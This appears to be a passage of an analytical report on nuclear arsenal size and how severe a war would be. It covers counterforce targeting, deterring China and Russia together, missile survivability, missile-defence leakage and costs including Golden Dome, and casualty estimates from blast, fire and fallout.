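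How much a counterforce plan spares cities depends on which military targets it includes. McKinzie's team describes four major options in the American plan of the late 1990s. The smallest covered nuclear forces and avoided cities as far as possible. The second added conventional forces and secondary airfields, the third leaders, and the fourth energy production and the factories that assembled weapons. The argument that counterforce targeting makes nuclear war less severe is fairly strong for the smallest option and weak for the largest. Acton thinks the largest kind of attack would kill tens of millions of people, and Lieber and Press call a counterforce-only policy a "costly fiction" because massive retaliation would hit cities anyway.

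#### Warheads kept back for cities

Large arsenals have enough warheads to attack both military forces and cities. The smallest American attack option did not target the enemy's political leaders, so that someone would be alive to negotiate. American planners have also long wanted to keep warheads in reserve for later in the war. Presidents could discourage attacks on American cities by threatening to use this reserve to destroy enemy cities.

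If the United States used 1,300 of its 1,670 deployed strategic warheads on an opponent's forces today, it would have about 370 left. The two attacks on Russian cities that McKinzie's team modelled used 150 and 192 warheads. An arsenal this large therefore lets the United States attack forces and still be able to attack cities. It would reduce the severity of a war only if both sides stopped after the attacks on forces.

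Acton thinks the United States would almost certainly avoid military targets in cities in the opening salvos of a limited nuclear war, to give its enemy a reason to do the same, but that this restraint would probably break down over time. No one has fought such a war, so both his view and the opposite one are judgements.

#### Firing before the missiles are hit

An attack on missiles works only if they are still there when the warheads arrive. A country that fires second will find many of the enemy's silos empty. McKinzie's team quotes a former aide to McNamara as saying, "If you're going to shoot at missiles, you're talking about first strike."

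The country under attack can also launch before the warheads land. Suppose it has 400 silo missiles with one warhead each. If it waits out the attack in the earlier example, about 31 missiles survive, and at 80 per cent reliability about 25 warheads explode on the attacker. If it launches on warning, about 320 explode, and the attacker has used 800 warheads on empty silos. In the formula for explosions, fear of a disarming attack raises both $s$, the share that survives, and $u$, the share that leaders launch. Russia has long been able to launch on warning, and the Pentagon thinks China is close to being able to.

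A study group that defended counterforce, convened by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in 2023, accepted that attacks on enemy weapons would probably not prevent death and destruction on a scale American leaders would find unacceptable. But it thought that saving some lives was still worthwhile. Acton, who quotes the group in *Optimal Deterrence*, a 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees, but argues that counterforce also makes a limited war more likely to become a large one, and that this has to be weighed against the lives saved.

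A large arsenal is most likely to reduce deaths if the opponent's is small. For this reason, Lieber and Press want the United States to keep disarming strikes as an option against North Korea. An arms race, however, makes both arsenals larger. If both sides in the silo example doubled their arsenals, the attacker would use 1,600 warheads on 800 silos and leave about 63 silos instead of 31. The attack would destroy about the same share of silos, but the retaliation would be twice as large and the fallout from the attack much greater.

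### Deterring two rivals at once

For decades American planners treated China as a "lesser included case", meaning they assumed that a force large enough for Russia would also be large enough for China. China's build-up has put that assumption in doubt. In October 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, which Congress had set up, concluded that American forces must be able to deter both countries at the same time. Its recommendations included preparing to deploy more warheads and building more bombers and air-launched cruise missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Posture Commission Report Calls for Broad Nuclear Buildup* (2023).

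The case for more warheads rests on counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's nuclear weapons. If American warheads are aimed at Chinese and Russian weapons, the United States needs more warheads as those arsenals grow. Franklin Miller, who helped to design American nuclear strategy, says the United States must be able to threaten the key assets of both countries "separately and in combination". Covering 320 more Chinese silos would require about 640 warheads, and commanders could not take them from the Russian plan without leaving Russian targets uncovered.

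Lieber and Press describe a related problem, the "third man in". If the United States retaliated against a Russian attack with much of its remaining arsenal, it would be exposed to China. American leaders might therefore hesitate to retaliate, and Russia might count on that. Lieber and Press worry much less about a joint attack by Russia and China, which they think very unlikely.

Supporters of a larger force differ widely on its size. Greg Weaver, in a paper for the Atlantic Council, argues that the United States may need more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. Heinrichs and Spring (2012), in *Deterrence and Nuclear Targeting in the 21st Century*, arrived at 2,700 to 3,000 before the discovery of China's new silos. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation has proposed about 4,625 by 2050. Mark Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, thinks the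 United States needs about that many now, which is more than its whole current stockpile. He also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that loading stored warheads to reach 3,500 would cost only about $100 million. Cost is therefore a poor argument against loading them, although a force of 3,500 would use up the entire strategic reserve.

Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023), in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, reply that the existing force is enough. Founders Pledge quotes a similar statement from that June by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, that the United States does not have to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them. On this view, deterrence depends on what the weapons that survive an attack could destroy. If about 100 warheads aimed at Russian cities would deter Russia, another 100 or so kept for China would deter China, however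 many silos China builds.

That reply depends on how many American warheads would survive. If only one in ten did, 1,670 deployed warheads would leave 167, short of the 200 needed for the two threats. But the 14 American missile submarines carry about 970 warheads, roughly 70 each, and Lieber and Press say that eight to ten submarines are normally at sea. If eight survived, they would have more than 550 warheads, so the present arsenal is large enough to retaliate against both countries as long as submarines can hide.

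Lieber and Press accept that destroying military targets in both countries after absorbing an attack would take many more warheads. They would therefore have the United States keep its present ability to attack enemy weapons, but threaten cities in reply to a massive attack on its homeland. Acton would stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and enemy leaders, and aim only at conventional forces and war-supporting industry. He thinks the United States could do this against both countries without adding warheads.

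Payne and Miller object that rulers in Moscow and Beijing value their weapons and their hold on power more than their citizens' lives, so the United States must threaten those things. Acton answers that a full-scale attack on conventional forces and industry would destroy either country as a functioning state, and any missiles it had left would be nearly worthless to its rulers. That seems right about the effects of an all-out war. It is less clear that the threat of one would deter rulers who expect to survive in a bunker with their missiles intact, because they may judge their losses differently.

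Opponents of the larger force also expect China and Russia to respond to it, since extra American warheads aimed at their missiles would threaten their ability to retaliate. Supporters say the response is already under way. One side of *In Denial?*, a 2025 exchange in Foreign Affairs, argues that China and Russia are expanding and introducing new kinds of weapon while the United States is not. That is true of China's warhead numbers but much less true of Russia's, since most of the recent rise in Russia's estimated stockpile came from analysts revising their figures.

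### Whether mobile missiles and submarines can still hide

If a state puts its missiles on trucks or submarines, an attacker can't target them by assigning two warheads to each silo. The attacker has to find the missiles, and the number of warheads it needs depends on how recently it saw them.

Suppose a missile launcher can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction, and an attacker fires as soon as a satellite sees it. During a 30-minute missile flight, the launcher could move up to 25 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,960 square kilometres. If the launcher is about as fragile as an ordinary building, a 455-kiloton warhead can destroy it within an area of about 88 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least 22 warheads. If the last sighting was an hour before launch, the attacker needs about 200. With a 15-minute flight and a fresh sighting, it needs about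 six. Real launchers keep mostly to roads, which helps the attacker, but the number still rises with the square of the time between the last sighting and the warheads' arrival.

Better sensors help mainly by shortening that time. Lieber and Press have argued since 2017 that satellites, drones and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces of all kinds easier to destroy. Machine learning could strengthen their case, because software can search images for launchers faster than human analysts. A state could then watch more ground more often, though software cannot find a launcher that no sensor has detected.

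Acton's 2025 report concentrates on this weakness. He argues that Lieber and Press's most detailed analysis, which covers North Korea, assumes that the country would handle its missiles badly. A launcher can hide under bridges, in tunnels or under some camouflage, and it can move between hiding places when no satellite or drone is overhead. US information about its position would soon be out of date. Lieber and Press acknowledge that their North Korean results do not apply directly to China and Russia, which are larger and have better defences and more missiles. For those two countries, Acton's argument is more convincing unless sensors can watch their launchers almost continuously.

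The public evidence on submarines is thinner because navies keep secret how quiet their boats are and how well they can track others. Lieber and Press note that Soviet submarines were vulnerable for significant parts of the Cold War, and conclude that no launcher, including a quiet American submarine, is certain to stay safe. Their evidence shows that a navy can lose its ability to hide its submarines, but not that any navy is losing it now. Acton suggests that American planners consider whether to refrain, in a crisis or war, from trailing Chinese and Russian missile submarines in their protected waters, which implies that American forces can sometimes follow them.

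Conventional weapons may now threaten silos too. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, calculated how close a weapon that burrows into the ground would have to explode to disable the missile inside. If such weapons are accurate enough, an attacker could use them against silos and save its nuclear warheads for other targets. An opponent could then no longer judge the threat to its silos by counting the attacker's nuclear warheads.

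Governments may build more weapons because they fear, without proof, that the ones they have are vulnerable. A state that wants 100 warheads to survive any attack needs 200 if it expects half to survive, 400 if new sensors make it fear that only a quarter would, and 1,000 if it fears that only a tenth would. Acton says the most reliable way to protect the ability to retaliate is to have more weapons than an enemy can destroy, and he thinks China is already doing this. The Heritage Foundation's *Russia and China Are Running in a Nuclear Arms Race*, which takes a much more favourable view of American nuclear strength, gives the same reason for the growth of both superpowers' arsenals early in the Cold War.

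A state that built 1,000 warheads because it expected to lose 900, and then lost only 400, would have 600 left to fire instead of 100.

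## Missile defence and the warheads built to beat it

Governments also build extra warheads to make up for those they expect an enemy's missile defence to stop. In the formula for explosions, a defence lowers $a$, the share of launched warheads that arrive and explode, so it makes a war less severe if nothing else changes. But a defence takes years to build, which gives the other side time to add warheads, and those warheads will still exist if the defence works badly.

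### Where a defender can stop a missile

A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight into three phases and explains why interception is hard in each.

A missile's engines burn for three to five minutes during the boost phase. The missile is then bright, easy to track and still carrying all its warheads, so one hit can stop them all. Interceptors on land or at sea cannot reach missiles deep inside Russia or China in time, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit, and satellites that fly low enough are over the wrong part of the Earth most of the time. The physicists calculate that the United States would need at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors to defend, even in principle, against one Hwasong-18, a fast-burning North Korean missile, and about 16,000 to defend against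 ten launched together.

Hitting a missile in its boost phase might also just change where the warhead explodes. Wright (2026) notes in *Space-based Missile Defense* that an interceptor that hits the booster probably leaves the warhead intact, so the warhead could still explode where it lands. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) add in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that it could land in a populated area or an allied country. If the missile came from Russia over the Arctic, that country could be Canada.

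In the midcourse phase the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives the defender time for several attempts to intercept them. But with no air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can release many metal-coated balloons and hide the real warhead inside one of them. The interceptor's own sensors pick up these objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. An attacker could also explode a warhead in space to blind the defender's radars. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create an electrically charged region more than 400 kilometres across, and many radars could not track objects in or behind it.

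Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only American system built to defend the country against intercontinental missiles, works in the midcourse phase. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, each of which releases a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead by colliding with it.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about 100 kilometres up, and lasts less than a minute. Air slows the decoy balloons and exposes the warhead, but an interceptor has to be very close to reach it in time. Terminal defences therefore suit small areas, such as an air base, a group of silos or a capital city.

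### How many warheads get through

Any interceptor may miss, so a defender fires several at each warhead. If each has a probability $p$ of destroying the warhead and the defender fires $n$ of them, the warhead gets through only if all $n$ miss:

$$\text{Leakage} = (1-p)^n$$

Suppose 100 warheads face 400 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The defender can fire four at each warhead, so leakage is one in sixteen, and about 6 warheads arrive. The attacker might respond with more warheads or with decoys that the defender cannot tell from warheads:

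| Attack | Interceptors per object | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 warheads, no defence | 0 | 100 |
| 100 warheads | 4 | 6 |
| 100 warheads and 300 decoys | 1 | 50 |
| 400 warheads | 1 | 200 |
| 400 warheads, defence fails | 1 | 400 |

Decoys and extra warheads both weaken the defence, but they affect severity differently. Decoys cannot raise the number of warheads that arrive above the original 100, while extra warheads can push it well above 100.

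The attacker could cancel out the defence with 267 warheads rather than 400. The defender could fire two interceptors at 133 of them and one at each of the rest, and about 100 would get through.

The formula assumes that interceptors fail independently. The physicists warn that failures may share a cause, such as a flaw in the design of every interceptor or a decoy that fools them all. Suppose a shared problem has a 20 per cent chance of defeating the whole defence, and each interceptor otherwise succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time. One interceptor still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but firing four at each of 100 warheads now lets through about 22 on average instead of 6. That average combines an 80 per cent chance that about two warheads arrive with a 20 per cent chance that all 100 do.

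The public evidence about $p$ is poor. The American system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the physicists' report, which suggests a value of 0.55. Even if those tests were a fair sample, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.32 and 0.77. With four interceptors per warhead, the defence would let through more than one warhead in five at the low end of that range and about one in 350 at the high end.

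The tests were also easier than a war would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and testers timed every successful test so that the sun lit the target against a dark background. By 2021 no test had included complex countermeasures, and the system has never faced several missiles at once. To improve the odds, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. At four per object, a single missile that released one warhead and ten convincing decoy balloons would use up all 44 interceptors.

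A defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking whether it hit, and firing again only if it missed. With $p$ at 0.5 and up to four attempts, this would take fewer than two interceptors per warhead on average, with the same leakage as firing all four at once. The American system has never been tested this way, and it probably could not reliably confirm that a warhead was destroyed.

### When a defence lowers severity

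A missile defence makes nuclear war less severe if the enemy does not respond, perhaps because it cannot afford more missiles. It also makes war less severe if the enemy adds only decoys and at least some interceptors still hit warheads.

A small defence can also protect a country that strikes first, because its enemy would already have lost most of its missiles. In the earlier example of an attack on 400 silos, about 25 warheads reached the attacker in retaliation. If the attacker had 100 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, it could fire four at each warhead, and one or two warheads would arrive. If the other side launched its missiles on warning, the same 100 interceptors would face about 320 working warheads, and about 270 would arrive.

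A country that fears a first strike therefore has reason to worry about a missile defence that could stop only a small part of its full force. It can add warheads or prepare to launch on warning, and either would increase the number of its warheads that reach their targets if the first strike happens.

If an attacker adds exactly enough warheads to offset a defence, and the defence works as well as the attacker expected, severity does not change. But planners who prepare for the "worst plausible case" will tend to overestimate the defence. Suppose an attacker wants 100 warheads to arrive and fears that each of the defender's 400 interceptors will succeed 80 per cent of the time. It would need to launch 420 warheads. If the interceptors really succeed half the time, 220 warheads arrive, more than twice the 100 that would have arrived with no defence and no added warheads.

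### The cost of one more warhead

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said that a missile defence should be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that each addition to it should cost less than the attacker would have to spend to overcome that addition. Otherwise the attacker can cancel out each improvement for less money.

Defences against long-range missiles do badly on this test. To keep the share of warheads that get through at one in sixteen, the defender must buy four interceptors for every warhead the attacker adds. The physicists estimate that a current American interceptor costs about $70 million, so four cost about $280 million. At Shulman's rough prices, a warhead and its share of a missile cost $26 million to $36 million, about a tenth as much. The next American interceptors will cost more than half a billion dollars each, including development. A decoy balloon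 costs almost nothing by comparison, and if the defender cannot tell it from a warhead, it uses up as many interceptors as a warhead would.

The cost gap is even wider in space. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of a defence with 7,800 orbiting interceptors. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, they could engage ten missiles launched together, with two shots at each, and would cost $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. An attacker might buy an eleventh missile for $50 million to $100 million. The interceptors could also engage missiles from other regions at the same time, but the attacker can launch all of its missiles from one place.

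CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America*, an essay supporting the programme, argues that cheaper rocket launches and mass production of satellites are changing these sums. Cheaper launches alone would not change them much, because CBO already assumed a launch price below today's, and at that price launches account for less than 5 per cent of the space layer's cost. Each satellite costs about $22 million and lasts about five years, so the United States would need to buy roughly 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for two decades.

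The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, so the United States could spend ten dollars on missile defence for every dollar North Korea spent on missiles, but it could not do that for long against China.

### Moscow, MIRVs and the ABM Treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build a defence around Moscow, using interceptors with nuclear warheads, which could destroy a target without hitting it. It ended up with 64 interceptor launchers there and never built the nationwide defence that American MIRVs were partly meant to overwhelm. As a result, almost all of the extra warheads that worked would have reached their targets.

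The American defence was also short-lived. McNamara rejected a heavy shield but, in the same speech, announced a light one, called Sentinel, against the few missiles that China might soon have. In 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which was meant to protect missile silos. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they agreed to have only one. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States built its site in North Dakota, but the House of Representatives voted to shut it down in October 1975, a day after it became fully operational.

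The treaty did not stop the superpowers from fitting MIRVs, but it mattered more to states with small arsenals. British planners judged their force by the "Moscow criterion", the ability to destroy the Soviet capital without American help. Britain could count on only one submarine at sea, with 16 Polaris missiles. Each missile carried three warheads that fell close together, so the defence around Moscow was a serious obstacle. If the Soviet Union had built thousands of interceptors, Britain would have needed a much larger force or a less demanding criterion.

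Britain's solution was Chevaline, a secret programme that cost about £1 billion and entered service in 1982. It replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys, which cut each submarine's load from 48 warheads to 32. If Moscow's interceptors had failed completely, fewer British warheads would have arrived after Chevaline than before it. The United States had responded to the same defence by adding warheads, but Britain could use decoys because it had one main target and did not need more warheads to cover others.

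The supporters' best evidence that defences need not cause arms races is what happened after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. Soofer (2024) points out in *First, we will defend the homeland*, an Atlantic Council report, that the American and Russian arsenals then shrank by two-thirds. But much of what the United States cut was Cold War surplus, and the defence it built was tiny. At four interceptors per warhead, its present 44 interceptors could engage 11 of the roughly 1,800 strategic warheads that Russia has deployed, so Russia had little need for more warheads.

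The day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia responded by renouncing START II, which had never come into force but would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). In 2018 Putin presented a heavy missile, a manoeuvring glide weapon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile as answers to American missile defences. These responses barely affected the size of Russia's stockpile, but without START II Russia kept land-based MIRVs that it could now load with more warheads.

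American interceptors mattered more to China because its force was small. The physicists quote James Miller, a former Pentagon official, who warned in 2019 that plans to use ship-based interceptors for homeland defence would make China's arsenal grow substantially. The arsenal did grow, but according to Zhang, Chinese leaders had settled the scale of their new force by 2016, so those particular plans could have reinforced the decision but not caused it.

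### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole United States against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The current plan for the programme, now called Golden Dome, starts with a narrower goal. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, set out two stages in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would link existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. By 2035 it would add new technologies, including lasers or other directed-energy weapons.

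Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but for a different system, which it designed from the president's order because the Pentagon would not share its plans. David Mosher, CBO's director of national security analysis, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* that the office had planned for a fairly large North Korean attack or a modest Russian or Chinese one.

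Even the $1.2 trillion system could not stop a full attack by Russia or China, according to CBO. Its 180 long-range ground-based interceptors, at a 50 per cent success rate, would stop about 90 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads. Salisbury CND's *Huge estimated cost increase of Golden Dome* (2026) summarises a report by physicians' groups opposed to the programme, in which more than 300 warheads get through in the best case. That figure is probably too low if Russia fires most of its deployed force.

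No American company has yet shown that an orbiting interceptor can hit a missile. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in space, but the next instalment is in doubt. Lawrence (2026) reported in November, in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, that a Republican-led Senate committee thought the programme's dependence on special budget bills threatened its success. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the programme's head has warned the effort would probably end without the extra money.

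Interceptors are also scarce. A CBO analysis found that the war with Iran had used up two-thirds of American missile interceptors (Oliverio, 2026, *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*). These must be mainly shorter-range types, some of which Soofer would like to use as extra layers of defence at home.

China and Russia jointly objected to Golden Dome in May 2025 and again in May 2026. They argue that a shield over the whole United States would upset the balance between offensive and defensive weapons, which the ABM Treaty had tried to preserve. If Golden Dome never works well, the worst result for severity would be the table's last row, in which the attacker adds warheads and the defence stops none.

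### The case for stopping a small attack

Most supporters of missile defence do not claim that it could stop a full-scale attack. Soofer proposes a defence that could stop about 100 Russian or Chinese warheads. He expects an enemy to threaten a few nuclear strikes on the United States to keep it out of a regional war, and wants the enemy to doubt that such strikes would succeed.

The formula for leakage gives this argument some support. Without a defence, an enemy that wants to destroy one American base as a warning needs to fire one or two warheads. If the defender fires four interceptors at each warhead, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the enemy needs 36 warheads to be 90 per cent sure that at least one gets through. An attack that large would no longer look like a warning and could bring massive retaliation, so the enemy might decide not to fire at all. If it fired anyway, about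 two warheads would get through, or all 36 if the defence failed.

Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, doubt that the United States can stop even small attacks. They note that one missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, a limited coercive strike could involve 60, and one Russian submarine acting without authority could launch about 100, all with sophisticated decoys. At four interceptors per warhead, the United States would need up to 40 interceptors for the accidental launch, 240 for the limited strike and about 400 for the submarine attack, not counting any used on decoys.

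A partial defence is easiest to justify against North Korea and accidental launches. North Korea has little money to respond, although it could add decoys cheaply, and an accidental launch would not include extra warheads meant to overwhelm the defence. A partial defence is harder to justify against China, because one that can stop 100 warheads in a limited strike can also stop 100 fired in retaliation.

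Suppose China wants 100 warheads to reach the United States after an American first strike, and expects half its force to survive. Without an American defence, it needs 200 warheads. Against 400 interceptors with a 50 per cent chance of success, 267 warheads must survive the first strike, so China needs about 534 in all. If China then fired first and the defence failed, up to 534 warheads would arrive instead of 200.

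## How many warheads would be used and how many people they would kill directly

For all 534 Chinese warheads to arrive, China's leaders would have to fire everything they had, and it is unclear whether any government would do that. The share of surviving warheads that leaders would launch, $u$ in the formula for explosions, is probably the most uncertain step in estimating deaths from the size of an arsenal. If leaders would fire the same small number of warheads whatever the size of their arsenals, a build-up would not make a war any worse, but if they would fire a fixed share, doubling the arsenals would double the explosions.

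### Stopping early or carrying on

A nuclear war could stay small because each side would still have a great deal to lose. After ten explosions most cities in both countries would be standing, and each government would know that the other had enough warheads left to destroy its remaining cities. Either could fire one or two warheads as a warning and then offer to stop. In such a war the rest of the stockpile would go unused, so having another thousand warheads would not change the number of deaths.

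In *Limited Nuclear War in East and West Germany*, Arkin, von Hippel and Levi (1982) examined two scenarios for a nuclear war confined to the two Germanies. They concluded that even the smallest attacks that served any military purpose would kill many millions of people, and that the war would probably grow into a global one.

Leaders who fear losing unfired weapons may launch their silo missiles on warning, which is one way a war might grow. Submarine crews face much less of this pressure. Adding warheads in silos therefore probably raises $u$ more than adding the same number at sea.

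The loss of command could increase or reduce the number of warheads used. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, modelled a Soviet attack that would hit 100 launch-control centres and 40 other command, radar and communications sites, including the White House and the Pentagon. Such an attack might prevent some launches, but it might also kill the people who could agree to stop, or cut them off from their forces.

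The size of an attack also depends on war plans, because a president in a hurry can order only what planners have prepared. Burr (2023), in *Cold War estimates of deaths in nuclear conflict*, describes two options that the Joint Chiefs of Staff offered in 1961. An attack using only the forces on alert would have killed about 80 million Soviet citizens, and one using the full force would have killed about 108 million. In 1974 President Nixon ordered planners to produce more limited options, but Burr finds that their options still required large numbers of weapons into the 1980s. The strategy that Pentagon officials previewed in August 2026 puts more emphasis on limited strikes, which might keep a war smaller if planners follow it.

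If a government is trying to disarm its enemy, larger arsenals lead almost automatically to more warheads being used, because the government must fire more for every silo the enemy has built.

### Evidence on how far a war would go

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other. In 1945 the United States dropped two nuclear bombs on Japan, which had none, so those attacks are a poor guide to how a nuclear exchange would go.

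War games have given mixed results, and they are weak evidence because the players know that nobody will die. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game in which the defense secretary secretly took part, limited nuclear strikes led to all-out war and half a billion deaths, according to the political scientist Paul Bracken. Reid Pauly studied declassified American games from earlier in the Cold War and found that senior players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all. Both findings could apply to real leaders, who might be slow to start using nuclear weapons and then unable to stop.

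Luisa Rodriguez's *How many people would be killed as a direct result* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) reports a more optimistic forecast. In 2018, a group of people with strong forecasting records gave an 84 per cent chance that fewer than ten weapons would explode if a state made a nuclear attack before 2021. But the question covered every nuclear-armed state, and a war between the United States and Russia might go differently. The climate scientist Alan Robock, whom Rodriguez also cites, doubts that two countries with huge arsenals would stop after a few explosions. Rodriguez puts the chance that Russia would attack American cities for their own sake, after an American first strike, at between 7 and 83 per cent, a range so wide that the chance seems close to unknown.

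Most published scenarios assume how many warheads would be used. In the National Academies' *The Baseline Nuclear Exchange*, a scenario for the mid-1980s, a committee assumed that half of the roughly 50,000 American and Soviet weapons would explode. The enemy would destroy or shoot down some of the rest, and others would fail or be held in reserve. The committee thought its figure was right to within a factor of two, so anywhere from a quarter of the weapons to all of them might explode. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress, examined each attack in isolation and assumed that no further attacks followed, an assumption its analysts called "questionable at best".

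If half of the roughly 3,470 strategic warheads that the United States and Russia deploy today exploded, there would be about 1,730 explosions. If both countries first loaded as many warheads as they could and half of those exploded, there would be about 3,050. The increase of about 1,300 depends entirely on the assumption that the share stays at half.

### Blast, fire and fallout

Blast and fire cause most of the deaths soon after a nuclear explosion over a city. The blast knocks down buildings and throws people and debris, while heat from the fireball burns people directly and starts fires. At Hiroshima the fires merged about 20 minutes after the explosion and burned almost everything within two kilometres.

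The standard way to estimate deaths is to calculate the peak air pressure at each distance and assume that people there would die at the same rate as people exposed to that pressure at Hiroshima. In 1986 the physicist Theodore Postol objected that a modern warhead would start a far larger fire than the Hiroshima bomb did, and that people deep inside it would have no time to get out. Daugherty and colleagues estimated that a one-megaton air burst over a city could burn everything within 8 to 15 kilometres. Their fire model predicted 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths as the pressure model.

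McKinzie and colleagues compared three methods for their two hypothetical attacks on Russian cities. One attack used 192 warheads of 475 kilotons from a single submarine, and the other used 150 warheads of 300 kilotons from silos. All the warheads exploded in the air.

| Method | Deaths from 192 submarine warheads | Deaths from 150 silo warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is inside a reinforced-concrete building | 17.6 million | 9.4 million |
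| Death rates depend on blast pressure | 34.9 million | 31.5 million |
| A mass fire kills everyone in a wide area | 54.3 million | 56.2 million |

The estimates differ threefold for the submarine attack and sixfold for the silo attack, although the number of warheads in each column is fixed. The top row is probably much too low, since Russians are unlikely to all be in concrete buildings, and McKinzie's team calls it highly conservative.

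Governments have tended to leave fire out of their casualty estimates. *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (National Security Archive, 2022) documents regular underestimates. Analysts who prepared one such estimate in 1969 admitted that their figures were too low because they had counted only blast. In 2015 the damage-assessment tools available to the American government still left out fire, according to *The Uncertain Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015).

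Fallout comes from the radioactive fragments left when uranium or plutonium splits, and the height of the explosion largely determines where they land. After an air burst, they rise into the upper atmosphere and come down over months or years, thinly spread and much less radioactive. If the warhead explodes close to the ground, the fireball sucks up soil, the fragments stick to it, and much of it falls back within a day in a band downwind.

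A silo can withstand very high pressure, so an attacker has to explode a warhead on or near the ground to destroy it, which produces intense fallout. Ordinary houses are much weaker, and an air burst severely damages them over about twice the area that a ground burst does. An attacker who wanted to destroy a city would therefore usually choose an air burst, which produces little or no local fallout. However, a ground burst can destroy the sturdiest tall steel or concrete buildings over a wider area. McKinzie's team found that using ground bursts against Russian cities would raise casualties, meaning deaths and injuries together, to nearly 60 million.

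Shelter can greatly reduce deaths from fallout. Daugherty and colleagues cite evidence that a wooden house cuts the radiation dose by a factor of about 2.5, a brick house by 5 and a basement by 10 to 20. People lose some of this protection if they have to go out for food and water. Estimates of the dose that would kill half of the people who received it range from 220 to 450 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). People who were already hungry, injured or cold would probably die at lower doses.

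### Deaths from attacks on nuclear forces

Official American estimates of the harm from a Soviet attack on military targets rose greatly within 16 months. In March 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told senators that a limited attack might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. That September he presented a calculation for an attack with a one-megaton warhead on each of the 1,054 American missile silos. According to Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, it showed about 800,000 civilian deaths if people had extensive civil defence and used it. A panel of experts working for Congress then asked the Pentagon to assume ground bursts, heavier attacks on bomber bases and more realistic shelter. In July 1975 the Pentagon estimated that an attack on silos, bomber bases and submarine bases would kill 3.2 million to 16.3 million people.

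Daugherty and colleagues redid the calculation in 1986 with a longer list of targets and more pessimistic assumptions about fire and radiation. The attack they modeled used 2,839 warheads, perhaps a third of those on Soviet strategic launchers at the time.

| Targets in the United States | Number | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos and launch-control centres | 1,116 | 2,232 |
| Bomber and refuelling-aircraft bases | 34 | 510 |
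| Nuclear navy bases | 16 | 32 |
| Weapon storage depots | 9 | 18 |
| Other command, radar and communications sites | 40 | 47 |
| **Total** | **1,215** | **2,839** |

They estimated 13 million to 34 million deaths, and 25 million to 64 million casualties when the seriously injured and ill are included. The range covers different winds, both models of blast and fire, and different assumptions about lethal doses and cancer. Fallout from the silo fields causes many of the deaths, but attacks on other targets also cause many because those targets are near cities. Each bomber base would receive 15 warheads, 14 of them exploding in a pattern around it to catch aircraft that had just taken off, and everyone within 13 to 17 kilometres would die. The Office of Technology Assessment had already pointed out that an attack on the submarine base near Charleston, South Carolina, would put more than 200,000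 people at risk from the immediate effects alone.

McKinzie's team modelled an attack in the opposite direction, by the United States on Russia, using the arsenals of 2001, when the United States had more than 7,000 strategic warheads. They estimated that 1,289 American warheads aimed at Russian nuclear forces would kill 8 million to 12 million people, and that fallout would create lethal conditions over more than 775,000 square kilometres. People there would have the best chance of surviving if they spent the first two days in a basement or high in an apartment block.

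The two studies roughly agree on how many people each warhead would kill in attacks on forces, with ranges of 4,600 to 12,000 in the 1986 study and 6,200 to 9,300 in the 2001 study. Under the pressure model, an attack on Russian cities from one submarine would kill about 180,000 people per warhead, at least 15 times as many as an attack on forces.

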